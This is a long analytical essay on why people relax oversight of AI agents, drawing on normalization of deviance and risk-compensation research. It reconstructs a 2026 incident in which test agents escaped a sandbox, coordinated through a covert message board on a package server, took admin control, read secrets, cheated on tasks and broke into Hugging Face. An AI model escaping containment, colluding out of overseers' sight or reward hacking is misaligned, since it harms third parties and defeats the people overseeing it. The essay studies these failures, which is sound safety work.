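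In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. In a passage Willison quotes, Rehberger says companies treat the output of language models "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe", although models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Companies let this output trigger important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they gradually relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

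Rehberger is right about that mistake, since a clean record is especially poor evidence of safety when nobody may have tried to attack the system. The comparison with NASA also fits because language models make mistakes so often that users expect them, just as engineers expected problems on every shuttle flight. A serious oddity is less likely to stand out when small ones are routine.

But normalization of deviance requires a standard that the group once held. NASA's engineers had one, because they originally expected no damage to the O-rings. Many people who use agents have never had a comparable standard. Someone who turned on bypass mode on their first day may be reckless, but they haven't drifted from an earlier practice. Nor have they drifted from Anthropic's advice to isolate the agent if they never adopted it.

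The idea fits better when a company once required a person to approve an agent's actions and then made more and more exceptions. To show that this happened, someone would need to compare what the company first required with what it later allowed, and find out why it made each change. A decline in human approval alone would not prove it, since the company might have replaced that approval with something better.

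People also get faster feedback from agents than NASA got from the shuttle. The 24 flights took nearly five years, and engineers could examine the O-rings only after the boosters came back. A programmer can watch an agent run hundreds of commands in a day and often learns within minutes that a change has broken something. Programmers can therefore learn a good deal from experience about an agent's ordinary mistakes, but much less about leaks, because a thief may use a stolen password months later and the victim may never connect the theft with the agent.

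Some of the relaxation since Rehberger wrote has also been based on good evidence. In the prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, nearly every attack failed. Those results are much more informative than an uneventful month because someone was trying to attack the models. A company that relaxes a rule after seeing them is learning from evidence, as long as it does so only for the models and types of attack tested. Relaxing the same rule a year earlier because nothing had gone wrong meant taking a larger risk than the evidence justified, even if the models later became safe enough.

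Experienced Claude Code users may rely more on auto-approval because they have learned which tasks are safe, or because they have not yet had an accident and have stopped worrying. The usage data do not show which reason is more common.

### Telling drift from learning before an accident

In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader called AlanS objects that it is useless to tell people to confront deviance when they see it, because it is "only 'deviance' in hindsight". An investigator who knows that the O-rings failed can find warnings about them in years of documents, but the engineers had to pick those warnings out from many others about parts that never failed.

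Vaughan tried to limit this problem by working first from documents written before the accident because, as she told Davies, she expected interviews to be "distorted by retrospection". But she still knew which part had failed, and so which documents to read.

Departures from procedure are also common in organizations that have not had an accident. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights, 49% of which included at least one intentional departure from procedure. It also cites data that crews continue 97% of unstable approaches to landing, although most airlines forbid it. Investigators who looked for broken rules on a randomly chosen safe flight would often find some, so finding them before a crash does not show that they caused it.

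The idea is useful only if people can recognize drift before they know the outcome. One way is to write down the original standard and compare every proposed exception with it, rather than with the most recent exception. NASA's O-ring reviews would have looked different if each had begun with the engineers' original expectation of no damage.

Evidence for relaxing a rule is also stronger when it comes from situations in which the danger could have appeared. A month of ordinary email provides little evidence of how an agent handles planted instructions, compared with a test that includes them.

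People who relax a safety rule because of what they have learned should be able to say beforehand what would make them tighten it again. Suppose a researcher treats every clean session as proof that the agent is safe and every near miss as proof that it can recover. The researcher will then give the agent more freedom after either outcome, and only a disaster would change their mind. The reasoning about the space shuttle's O-rings came close to this, since clean flights seemed to confirm that the joint was safe and expected damage seemed to confirm that engineers understood it.

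Anyone who relaxes a rule needs another way to find out if they were wrong. The Bedford pilots had none, because the check they skipped would have revealed the locked controls. A researcher who turns off permission prompts and keeps no log has a similar problem with any action that leaves no visible damage.

A group can apply these tests only to a few standards that matter enough to justify it. The shuttle had unexpected problems on every mission, and NASA could never have flown it if every departure from the original predictions had grounded it. The tests also require a record of past decisions. When OpenAI staff saw warning signs and let a test continue, for example, that decision could not be identified as drift without knowing what they had accepted before.

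Suppose a researcher approves every email an agent drafts and wants to let it send them without approval. The researcher could decide to do this after 300 consecutive drafts with no serious mistake, all from the same model and some in reply to messages with planted instructions. They could keep a copy of everything the agent sends, and go back to approving drafts after one serious mistake or a change of model.

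Three hundred clean drafts would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. At that rate, an agent that sends 50 emails a week could still make one serious mistake every two weeks, so the researcher might decide to wait for a longer record. Another researcher might stop reading the drafts after a good month. Both agents could then send perfect email for a year, but only the first researcher would have had good reason to expect it.

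## Do safeguards lead people to take more risk?

People may give an agent more freedom because nothing has gone wrong or because they have added a safeguard. A researcher who moves an agent into a sandbox might run it more often, watch it less or connect it to an account they would otherwise have kept away from it. If they do enough of this, the sandbox won't make them any safer. Economists and psychologists have argued about this possibility for decades, mostly using evidence from driving, where governments introduce safety measures and count the deaths before and after.

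### Wilde's feedback loop

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed the strongest version of the idea in 1982 and called it risk homeostasis, by analogy with the way the body keeps its temperature steady. In his theory, people have a target level of risk, which they accept in return for an activity's benefits. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, lists four things that set the target: the benefits and drawbacks of cautious behavior, and those of dangerous behavior. A taxi driver paid by the trip gains more from speeding than someone out for a Sunday drive, so the taxi driver's target should be higher.

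The theory works as a loop:

1. People estimate how much risk they currently face.
2. They compare this estimate with their target.
3. If they feel safer than the target requires, they take more risk. If they feel less safe, they take less.
4. Everyone's adjusted behavior produces an accident rate.
5. People gradually learn about those accidents and revise their estimates.

Suppose a town straightens a dangerous bend. Drivers feel safer there and speed up until the road feels as risky as it did before. Wilde concluded that a country's long-run accident rate depends on how much risk its people will tolerate, and that a safety measure has a lasting effect only if it changes that tolerance. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) lists the methods he suggested for changing it, including rewarding drivers who have not crashed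 and punishing those who have.

People can also adjust without changing how they drive. On a wet day, a motorcyclist could ride more slowly, take the train or stay at home. A study that only measures speed would miss the last two.

### Peltzman's economic version

Risk compensation is the weaker claim that people take more risk when they feel better protected. The extra risk might offset only a small part of the protection.

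The idea that safeguards lead people to take more risk is often called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who made the best-known early argument for it in 1975. He used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to study the safety equipment that American law required in new cars from the 1960s, such as seat belts and padded instrument panels. He concluded that the rules had not reduced highway deaths, and that more pedestrians had died and more accidents had damaged only property.

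Peltzman explained this by how drivers weigh speed against the risk of death. A safer car makes fast driving less deadly, so drivers go faster. How much faster depends on their preferences, and most could use part of the added safety for speed and keep the rest. Peltzman's data seemed to show that riskier driving completely offset the safety gains. Wilde's theory required a complete offset, but Peltzman's did not. Crandall and Graham later extended the data to 1981 and took more factors into account. According to Vrolix, they found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

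Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher and one of Wilde's fiercest critics, offered a simple way to compare these claims in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers predict if nobody alters their behavior, and *f* represents how people respond. If a device should cut deaths by 25% and *f* is −0.4, the actual cut is 15%. When *f* is 0, changes in behavior have no effect on the result, and when *f* is −1, they cancel the whole benefit. Below −1 the safety measure does harm, and above 0 people become more careful. Wilde's theory implies that *f* will eventually reach −1 for any safety measure that leaves the target unchanged.

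### Munich taxis with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without these brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the study as a direct test of risk homeostasis. The study used accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observations of driving from 1985 and 1986.

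Drivers randomly assigned cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, although the difference could have been due to chance. They also drove faster, turned more sharply in curves and held their lanes less accurately. This is much better evidence than most traffic statistics because reckless drivers could not choose the better brakes.

The result fits full homeostasis but doesn't establish it. A German estimate from 1986 predicted that anti-lock brakes would reduce severe crashes by only 10 to 15%, and a study of one taxi fleet could easily miss an effect that small. Evans argues that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented, which would mean the brakes still reduced total harm. But a separate analysis of one year of accidents at the same company found no difference in severity, so this remains uncertain.

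Other drivers may not respond the same way. In an experiment by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, people drove instrumented cars for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without. The type of brakes had no significant effect on any measure of their driving. Taxi drivers drive all day and can earn more by arriving sooner, so they are more likely to notice better brakes and have more reason to use them to save time.

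A safeguard's benefits can be offset for reasons unrelated to how people respond to feeling safe. American crash data from 1992 and 1993 show that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The simplest explanation is that cars with anti-lock brakes stopped faster than the cars behind them could.

### Sweden changes sides

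Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Planners had expected a temporary increase in danger, but deaths and injuries fell sharply at once and then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Supporters of Wilde's theory often cite this as proof, arguing that drivers took more care because they felt less safe, then relaxed as they got used to the change.

The initial fall in accidents is good evidence that people respond to danger they can feel, but the return to the old rate is much weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. As Hoyes and colleagues point out, neither side of the road is intrinsically more dangerous. Once Swedish drivers were used to the right, they faced about the same risks as before, so almost any theory would predict about the same number of accidents. Testing whether people aim for a fixed level of risk would require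 a permanent change in how dangerous the roads were.

### Overtaking in a simulator

Hoyes and colleagues tried to run a controlled test. Seventy people drove in a simulator for ten minutes behind cars traveling at 20 to 30 mph and for ten minutes behind cars traveling at 30 to 40 mph. Oncoming cars kept the same speed in both conditions. Passing a faster car takes longer, so the faster traffic left less time to overtake safely.

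Drivers hit fewer cars in the condition that was meant to be riskier, and they began fewer overtakes with an oncoming car in view. Hoyes and colleagues call these results the clearest support so far for Wilde's theory. But participants also drove faster and followed the car in front more closely in that condition.

A simpler explanation for the fall in collisions is that drivers have less need to pass the car ahead when it goes faster. Hoyes and colleagues reply that people in earlier work with the simulator still overtook at these speeds, and that both people in a pilot study found the second condition more dangerous. But two people's judgments are weak evidence of which condition was riskier, and nobody could get hurt in the simulator.

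Even without these problems, the experiment could not have produced evidence against the theory. Hoyes and colleagues acknowledge that Wilde allows people's first response to be too small, exactly right or too large, so "any finding could have been reconciled" with the theory. The participants responded too strongly, which shows that they compensated but not that they were returning to a target level of risk.

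### Why critics reject full homeostasis

In 1986 Evans published seven sets of accident data that he believed refuted the theory. Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, replied that one set was consistent with it, another was in error, and others left out changes in the economy or in how much people drove. He conceded that answering Evans did not prove the theory right. He wrote that both sides could argue about old accident records "ad infinitum", and he called for well-controlled field experiments.

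Evans's 1991 chapter compares expected and actual safety in 24 cases. Some measures worked as expected, some worked less well, and a few backfired. In an American study, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians, relative to the number crossing, at painted crosswalks as at unmarked ones. The paint may have made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. Backfires are a problem for full homeostasis too, since it would keep risk constant, not increase it. Evans's classifications are rough, though, and he says the uncertainty is usually too great to give an exact value of *f*.

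Long-term trends are harder for Wilde to explain. In a published debate, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002), Wilde's opponents noted that deaths of American car occupants per mile traveled fell by nearly two-thirds between 1964 and 1990, and attributed 90% of the fall to changes in vehicles. Average speeds would have had to roughly triple for deaths per hour of driving to stay the same.

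A defender of risk homeostasis can still switch to another measure, such as deaths per person, which could stay constant if people drove three times as far. They could also say that the level of risk people accept had fallen. Wilde (1994), in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, found that road deaths per person in seven countries rose and fell with the economy, and he interpreted this as a change in how much risk people accepted. But people also tend to drive more when the economy is doing well, which would increase deaths even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed.

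The theory is hard to test, mainly because nobody can measure the target separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain. If researchers infer it from the accident rate, a steady rate means the target stayed the same and a falling rate means it fell, so no accident rate could contradict the theory. Wilde also didn't say clearly how long people take to adjust, and a driver who becomes safer on one road may take more risk somewhere nobody is measuring.

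Most researchers reject full homeostasis, partly because the evidence contradicts its simple version and partly because its more flexible versions predict little. Many of them still accept that people respond to some safety measures by taking more risk.

### When people compensate

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund reviewed the debate and proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. People have to notice the safety measure, and it has to affect them, by changing the task or making them feel safer. They also need a reason to behave differently, such as a wish to arrive sooner, and the freedom to do so, which drivers usually have because police can't watch every road.

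Better brakes meet all four conditions, but a reinforcing beam hidden inside a car door fails the first. Evans knew of no invisible safety change that had produced a measurable response from drivers.

People also seem to compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make accidents less harmful. A driver feels good brakes every day but feels the benefit of a seat belt only in a crash. Evans uses several kinds of evidence to estimate that *f* for compulsory seat belts is between −0.1 and 0.2, or close to no response. However, Harvey and Durbin found that after Britain's seat-belt law took effect in 1983, casualties fell by 23% among car drivers, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were reluctant to blame the law because other things might have changed at the same time.

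People have made a similar argument about bicycle helmets. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in a task where it could not protect them. This result is odd for Wilde's theory, because the helmet did not change the risk they faced. The experiment also doesn't show that people ride more dangerously in traffic when they wear a helmet.

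*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 systematic review of meta-analyses, found little sign that cyclists who wear helmets take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. In one of the analyses it covers, Olivier and Creighton adjusted for possible risk compensation and got almost the same estimate of protection. The review leaves open whether helmets make cyclists slightly more or less careful. Cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets, which makes it hard to separate a helmet's effect on behavior from the caution its wearer already had.

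Experiments with face masks show partial compensation more clearly. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), experimenters asked thousands of pedestrians in Paris for directions, sometimes while wearing a mask. Pedestrians stood about 1 to 4 cm closer to a masked experimenter. In a virtual-reality version with 64 people, participants came 12 to 18% closer to a masked character. Those who didn't think the mask reduced their risk showed no clear change, so the others probably came closer because they felt safer.

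This is the psychological process that Wilde described, but masks still helped even when Aranguren and colleagues assumed that a mask only halved the risk of infection and that people came 15 cm closer. However, people may also take more risk by going out more, which an experiment that begins when two people meet cannot detect. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home under mask orders. They went to restaurants more often, and it was unclear whether infections rose or fell as a result.

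### How much of a sandbox's benefit could people use up?

AI agent users could likewise respond to a sandbox by running the agent more often or by putting more at stake in each run. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a researcher runs an agent 1,000 times a year, each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, and serious harm costs 40 hours of work. The expected loss is

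runs × chance of harm per run × loss = 1,000 × 0.001 × 40 = 40 hours a year

A sandbox then cuts the chance of harm to 1 in 10,000 per run.

| What the researcher does with the sandbox | Runs a year | Loss if harm occurs | Expected yearly loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 1,000 | 40 hours | 4 hours | Down 90% |
| Runs the agent twice as often | 2,000 | 40 hours | 8 hours | Down 80% |
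| Runs it ten times as often | 10,000 | 40 hours | 40 hours | None |
| Runs it twice as often, with access to things worth five times as much | 2,000 | 200 hours | 40 hours | None |
| Runs it twice as often, with access to things worth ten times as much | 2,000 | 400 hours | 80 hours | Doubles |

Full homeostasis predicts that exposure will grow tenfold, leaving no gain in safety. If the number of runs only doubles, the researcher keeps most of the benefit, and *f* in Evans's formula is about −0.11. Few people could find ten times as much work for an agent just because it had become safer, so extra runs alone probably won't cancel the whole benefit.

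Giving the agent more access could do this much more easily. A researcher might start with an agent that can reach only a test project and later give it a copy of a research archive or a login to a shared server. Either step can multiply the possible loss by far more than ten. A login can also weaken the sandbox by letting the agent affect things outside it. If this raised the chance of harm to 1 in 2,000, doubling the number of runs would bring the expected loss back to 40 hours, even if each accident were no worse than before.

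A sandbox can still be useful even if the total loss stays the same. Running the agent ten times as often for the same expected damage may be a sensible trade for the researcher. But if the agent works on colleagues' files, those colleagues, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study, would bear some of the added risk and might receive none of the benefit.

Sandboxes meet Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation fairly well. The user usually knows about the sandbox, it can remove most permission prompts, and there is nearly always more work for an agent to do. On a personal laptop, nobody else limits what the user connects to the agent, though an employer that controls logins can partly restrict this. Users are less likely to compensate when a company quietly trains a model to resist planted instructions, at least if they don't read about the change.

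### Do agent users compensate?

No published data appear to settle whether safeguards lead people to take more risk. The most suggestive evidence is that Claude works much longer between interruptions in auto mode. Users might be leaving the agent alone because they feel protected, but auto mode also removes most of the prompts that used to stop the work, so the stretches would get longer even if users felt no safer. Convenience could also explain any increase in how much users get done in auto mode.

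Anthropic found a lower share of harmful sessions in auto mode, but we can't tell from this whether safeguards lead people to take more risk either, because a user who runs many more sessions could still suffer as much harm in total.

A good experiment would separate the effects of feeling safer and having fewer interruptions. Researchers could recruit experienced programmers for six weeks of paid work with an agent. The same hidden filter would block dangerous commands for everyone and otherwise have no effect on the work. Researchers would tell a random half of the participants about the filter and how well it works. Within each group, they would give a random half frequent permission prompts and the other half only a few.

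Participants would choose how many tasks to give the agent, how long to leave it unsupervised and which accounts to connect. They would lose part of their pay if the agent destroyed something. Some accounts would belong to other participants, who would share the loss, so the experiment could also measure whether people take more risk at someone else's expense.

If convenience explains people's behavior, those who see fewer prompts should use the agent more, and knowing about the filter should make little difference. If people compensate, those who know about the filter should take more risk than others who see the same number of prompts. Researchers could also ask everyone to estimate the danger, as Aranguren and colleagues did. People whose estimates didn't fall after they learned about the filter should not behave differently.

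The same experiment could test full homeostasis. If participants believed that the filter made each run ten times safer, they would have to increase their exposure about tenfold to return to their old level of risk. An effect that large should be easy to detect. Wilde's supporters would need to agree beforehand that six weeks is long enough and that changing the number of prompts does not change people's target level of risk. Otherwise they could explain almost any result afterward.

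### What this can explain about experts

Expertise can work like a safeguard. Someone who can recognize a dangerous command and rebuild a broken computer has less to fear from an agent, and may therefore take more risk. Evans cites a study in which people with American national racing licenses had more crashes on ordinary roads than comparable drivers. He adds that people who like risk may be more likely to seek a license, and that they might have crashed even more without the training. The same uncertainty would affect any comparison between safety researchers and other agent users.

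Summer Yue's accident partly fits this pattern. If her written precautions made her comfortable enough to connect her real inbox, that was risk compensation. But her earlier success with the toy inbox may have done more to make her comfortable.

Buck Shlegeris's behavior is harder to explain this way. He had added no protection that could have made him feel safer, and a person trying to keep risk constant should have become more careful once the agent began the upgrade. Wilde's theory could explain this by counting amusement as a benefit that raised his target level of risk, but it could have explained the opposite just as well if he had stopped the agent. The same problem arises with Simon Willison, who says he uses bypass mode on his Mac because it is convenient. Saying that he has a high target level of risk adds nothing to that explanation.

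Experts also need accurate feedback to keep their actual risk near a target, and they get little feedback about leaks. A researcher could therefore feel as safe as last year while facing much more danger, or keep avoiding a useful agent that had become safe enough to use.

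## What happened when a lab's staff saw warning signs and let a test go on?

A large AI lab has protections that a researcher working alone on a laptop usually lacks, such as monitoring tools and staff on call for alerts. OpenAI had both in the summer of 2026, when its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the seven weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff noticed related behavior at least three times, and on one of those occasions they advised that the test did not need to stop.

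### A hacking test with fewer safeguards

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it uses such tests to measure a model's hacking ability and decide what safeguards the model needs. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package server that could reach the internet, and many of them shared one login to that server.

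OpenAI had turned off several safeguards that it applies when customers use its models. It had good reason to turn off some of them, such as the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, which would have blocked the test itself. It's harder to see why OpenAI did not use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, since a monitor that only raises alerts need not interfere with the work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but this may be generous because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

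The test was informal in that the agents' work did not go through the checks OpenAI applies to its products. In early experiments after the incident, running models with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT reduced their tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure during ExploitGym by as much as a factor of 100. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the attack because the company used it only internally.

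In other respects the test was much more formal than Shlegeris's session with his desktop. OpenAI had designed the network limits in advance, a security tool monitored for unusual activity, and responders investigated its alerts. OpenAI also had less right to be casual than Shlegeris did, because Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

### Late May: a team notices

The trouble began in training runs on May 12, when an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

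Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it concluded, whom it told or whether it considered stopping anything. The team may have reported the problem to people who did nothing, decided it was harmless or moved on. Constantin writes that OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run, but the only recorded advice to let a test run came a month later.

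Letting risky behavior continue during training can reinforce it, because training reinforces whatever a model did to succeed. Shlegeris did not face this risk because he was using a finished model. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. That model had been in training while the first message board existed, and in July agents running on it built a new one. This doesn't prove that stopping in May would have prevented the break-in, but waiting could have made the model's behavior worse.

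OpenAI revealed the May sighting only on August 26. Earlier that month, after OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reported that staff had gone weeks without noticing the agents' behavior. Both accounts could be true of different people at the company. But the public record of what staff knew changed considerably in three weeks, and it may change again because OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff responded.

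### June 27: the advice not to stop

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which network services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found agents using the package server as an improvised message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

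OpenAI does not say why this advice was given, who received it, or who made the final decision. Its table of key events and the timeline in its public summary both leave out June 27.

The staff's decision to let the test continue is the clearest case of toleration in the incident, because they knew about the behavior and considered whether to stop the test. Letting a test continue is probably the right response to most alerts, but outsiders can't assess the reasons for this decision while OpenAI keeps them private.

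The responders seem to have missed the most serious part, which was that agents had gained administrator access to the package server on the evening of June 26 and created two administrator accounts. The earliest date OpenAI gives for responders finding evidence of this is July 5. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code on the server came on June 29, so if staff had stopped the test on June 27 and searched the server, they might have removed the agents before the agents could run code there.

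These responders may not have been AI safety researchers. OpenAI describes them only as on-call response staff, and people who answer alerts about port sweeps are often security or infrastructure engineers. An engineer with that background might recognize an intruder immediately but have little idea what it means when a model's agents begin cooperating without permission.

### July 5 to 7: repairs and a restart

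The agents kept using the package server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized account, along with added programs that could run commands, and realized that someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the server offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of July 6, they had also removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the known route to administrator access, and told JFrog, which develops the server software, about the flaw.

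Hacking tests resumed on July 7. The recorded reason was that the repairs were in place, but OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart. The repairs may well have looked successful, because agents had tried three times on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server and failed each time. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight UTC on July 8.

Staff had repaired the flaws they knew about, but the conditions that led agents to look for flaws remained. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. A persistent agent with an impossible task and access to a server had a strong incentive to look for another flaw. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the July message board were among those 198.

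According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time of the July repairs. On-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, on June 27, but the information had apparently not reached their leaders. Rebuilding the server erased the board, but only as a side effect.

### July 8 to 20: the break-in

On July 8, agents created a new message board and began sharing ways to cheat on the test. They found Hugging Face login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and several previously unknown software flaws to break into the company's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

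There is no sign that OpenAI staff saw any of this as it happened, though they may have tolerated the conditions that made it possible. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an attacker had broken in, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package server. Responders again traced the alert to ExploitGym, and this time they began stopping the test, at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the test to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role the following day, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible.

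The alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from the same test, but staff stopped it only in response to the second. By July 19 they knew that agents had taken over the package server once before, and the new alert concerned access to OpenAI's own systems. Either fact could explain the different decision, but OpenAI has not said whether either did.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, the organization Shlegeris heads, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents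 in these tests, so the great majority did not use the board.

At this scale, nobody could have supervised the test the way a programmer watches one agent in a terminal. Wijk and colleagues had only about 1,300 transcripts and still needed AI agents to read most of the material, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Staff therefore depended on automatic alerts to know where to look, and anyone who dismissed an alert lost one of the few chances to notice a problem.

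The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment and had access to the agents' unedited reasoning, but OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any nonpublic information from their account. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that, when drafting and editing, they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

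The June 27 decision fell within the dates OpenAI had set, but almost every transcript the investigators reviewed was from July 7 or later. Their agreement covered the agents' actions and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. They did not try to find out why staff let the test continue, so their silence is not evidence for or against OpenAI's account.

Anyone can read what the agents wrote to themselves before attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI has not published any message in which an employee discusses whether to stop the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, also complains that the technical report contains essentially no employee reasoning.

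### Why did staff let the test continue?

OpenAI's own account mostly supports the explanation that warnings did not reach the right people. The company admits to weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs. On July 5, for example, its leaders did not know about the message board. If they had known about the May sighting and the June alert, they could have seen that agents kept finding ways to communicate and reach the internet. They might then have hesitated to restart the tests after repairing one server.

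But poor communication explains the July restart much better than it explains the June advice. The on-call staff already knew about the message board and the agents' route through the network. Hearing what happened in May might have persuaded them that the problem was persistent, but what they knew was serious enough. This explanation is also fairly comfortable for a company, because it means nobody who knew all the facts accepted the risk.

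The responders may instead have had the facts but treated them as an ordinary security or reliability problem. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". The July repairs fit that description, since staff closed the security holes and replaced the credentials but let the same models return to the same tasks. An engineer who thinks the flaws are the problem will consider it solved once they are fixed, but one who asks why the agents were attacking the server would expect them to try again.

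This way of thinking could also have made the June alert seem less alarming. A port sweep by an unknown intruder is an emergency, but once the responders traced this one to ExploitGym, a hacking test, they may have seen it as something the test was supposed to produce, even though it meant that agents were acting outside their sandbox. No published document confirms that they reasoned this way. OpenAI's remark about a security issue is about the whole Hugging Face incident, not the June alert. And many security engineers would isolate a system after finding an unapproved route through their network, whatever was using it.

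Staff might also have become used to agents breaking rules. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem in all leading language models. Most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in a project's history, and it notes that developers sometimes want clever shortcuts.

Vaughan's theory requires more than familiarity, though, and OpenAI has published no series of decisions like NASA's reviews of the O-rings. The May team and the June responders may have been different people who never spoke. OpenAI learned how quickly some of the cheating had grown only when it reviewed old training runs after the attack, and staff could not have become used to a trend that nobody had measured. The company's older incident records could settle whether the theory applies if they show responders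 repeatedly closing similar alerts as expected behavior.

There is stronger evidence of pressure to finish tests, but it comes from an earlier period. In a New York Times article that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees describe emailing executives months before the attack to warn that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times saw the messages, and the employees say that no new security measures followed. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) adds that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

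OpenAI disputes this impression. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese-language summary of the Times article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. According to the same summary, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday security decisions. No published evidence shows whether either heard about the June alert.

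Nothing connects the executives' emails to June 27. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a release date can't fully explain why its tests continued, although the tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. Still, pressure can affect decisions without anyone giving an order. On-call engineers who know that management wants tests to finish quickly may demand stronger evidence before recommending a stop. Testing restarted two days after responders found that agents had taken over a server. Such pressure could explain the restart, but so could engineers believing they had fixed the problem.

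These explanations can reinforce each other. An engineer who considers an event routine has no reason to report it to a leader, and is more likely to consider it routine when a delay would be unwelcome. On current evidence, poor communication and a narrow view of the threat explain the July restart fairly well, though pressure may also have contributed. The June advice is still largely unexplained.

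### Judging June 27 without hindsight

OpenAI is not entirely consistent about whether its staff should have responded sooner. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its public summary, published the same day, it wrote "should have", which admits fault rather than merely noting that an earlier response was possible.

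On June 27, the responders knew that a hacking test had produced a port sweep, that agents were communicating without permission, and that the agents had found a route through the network. Nobody could have known then about the 700 attacking agents or the damage to Hugging Face, so it would be unfair to judge the responders by them.

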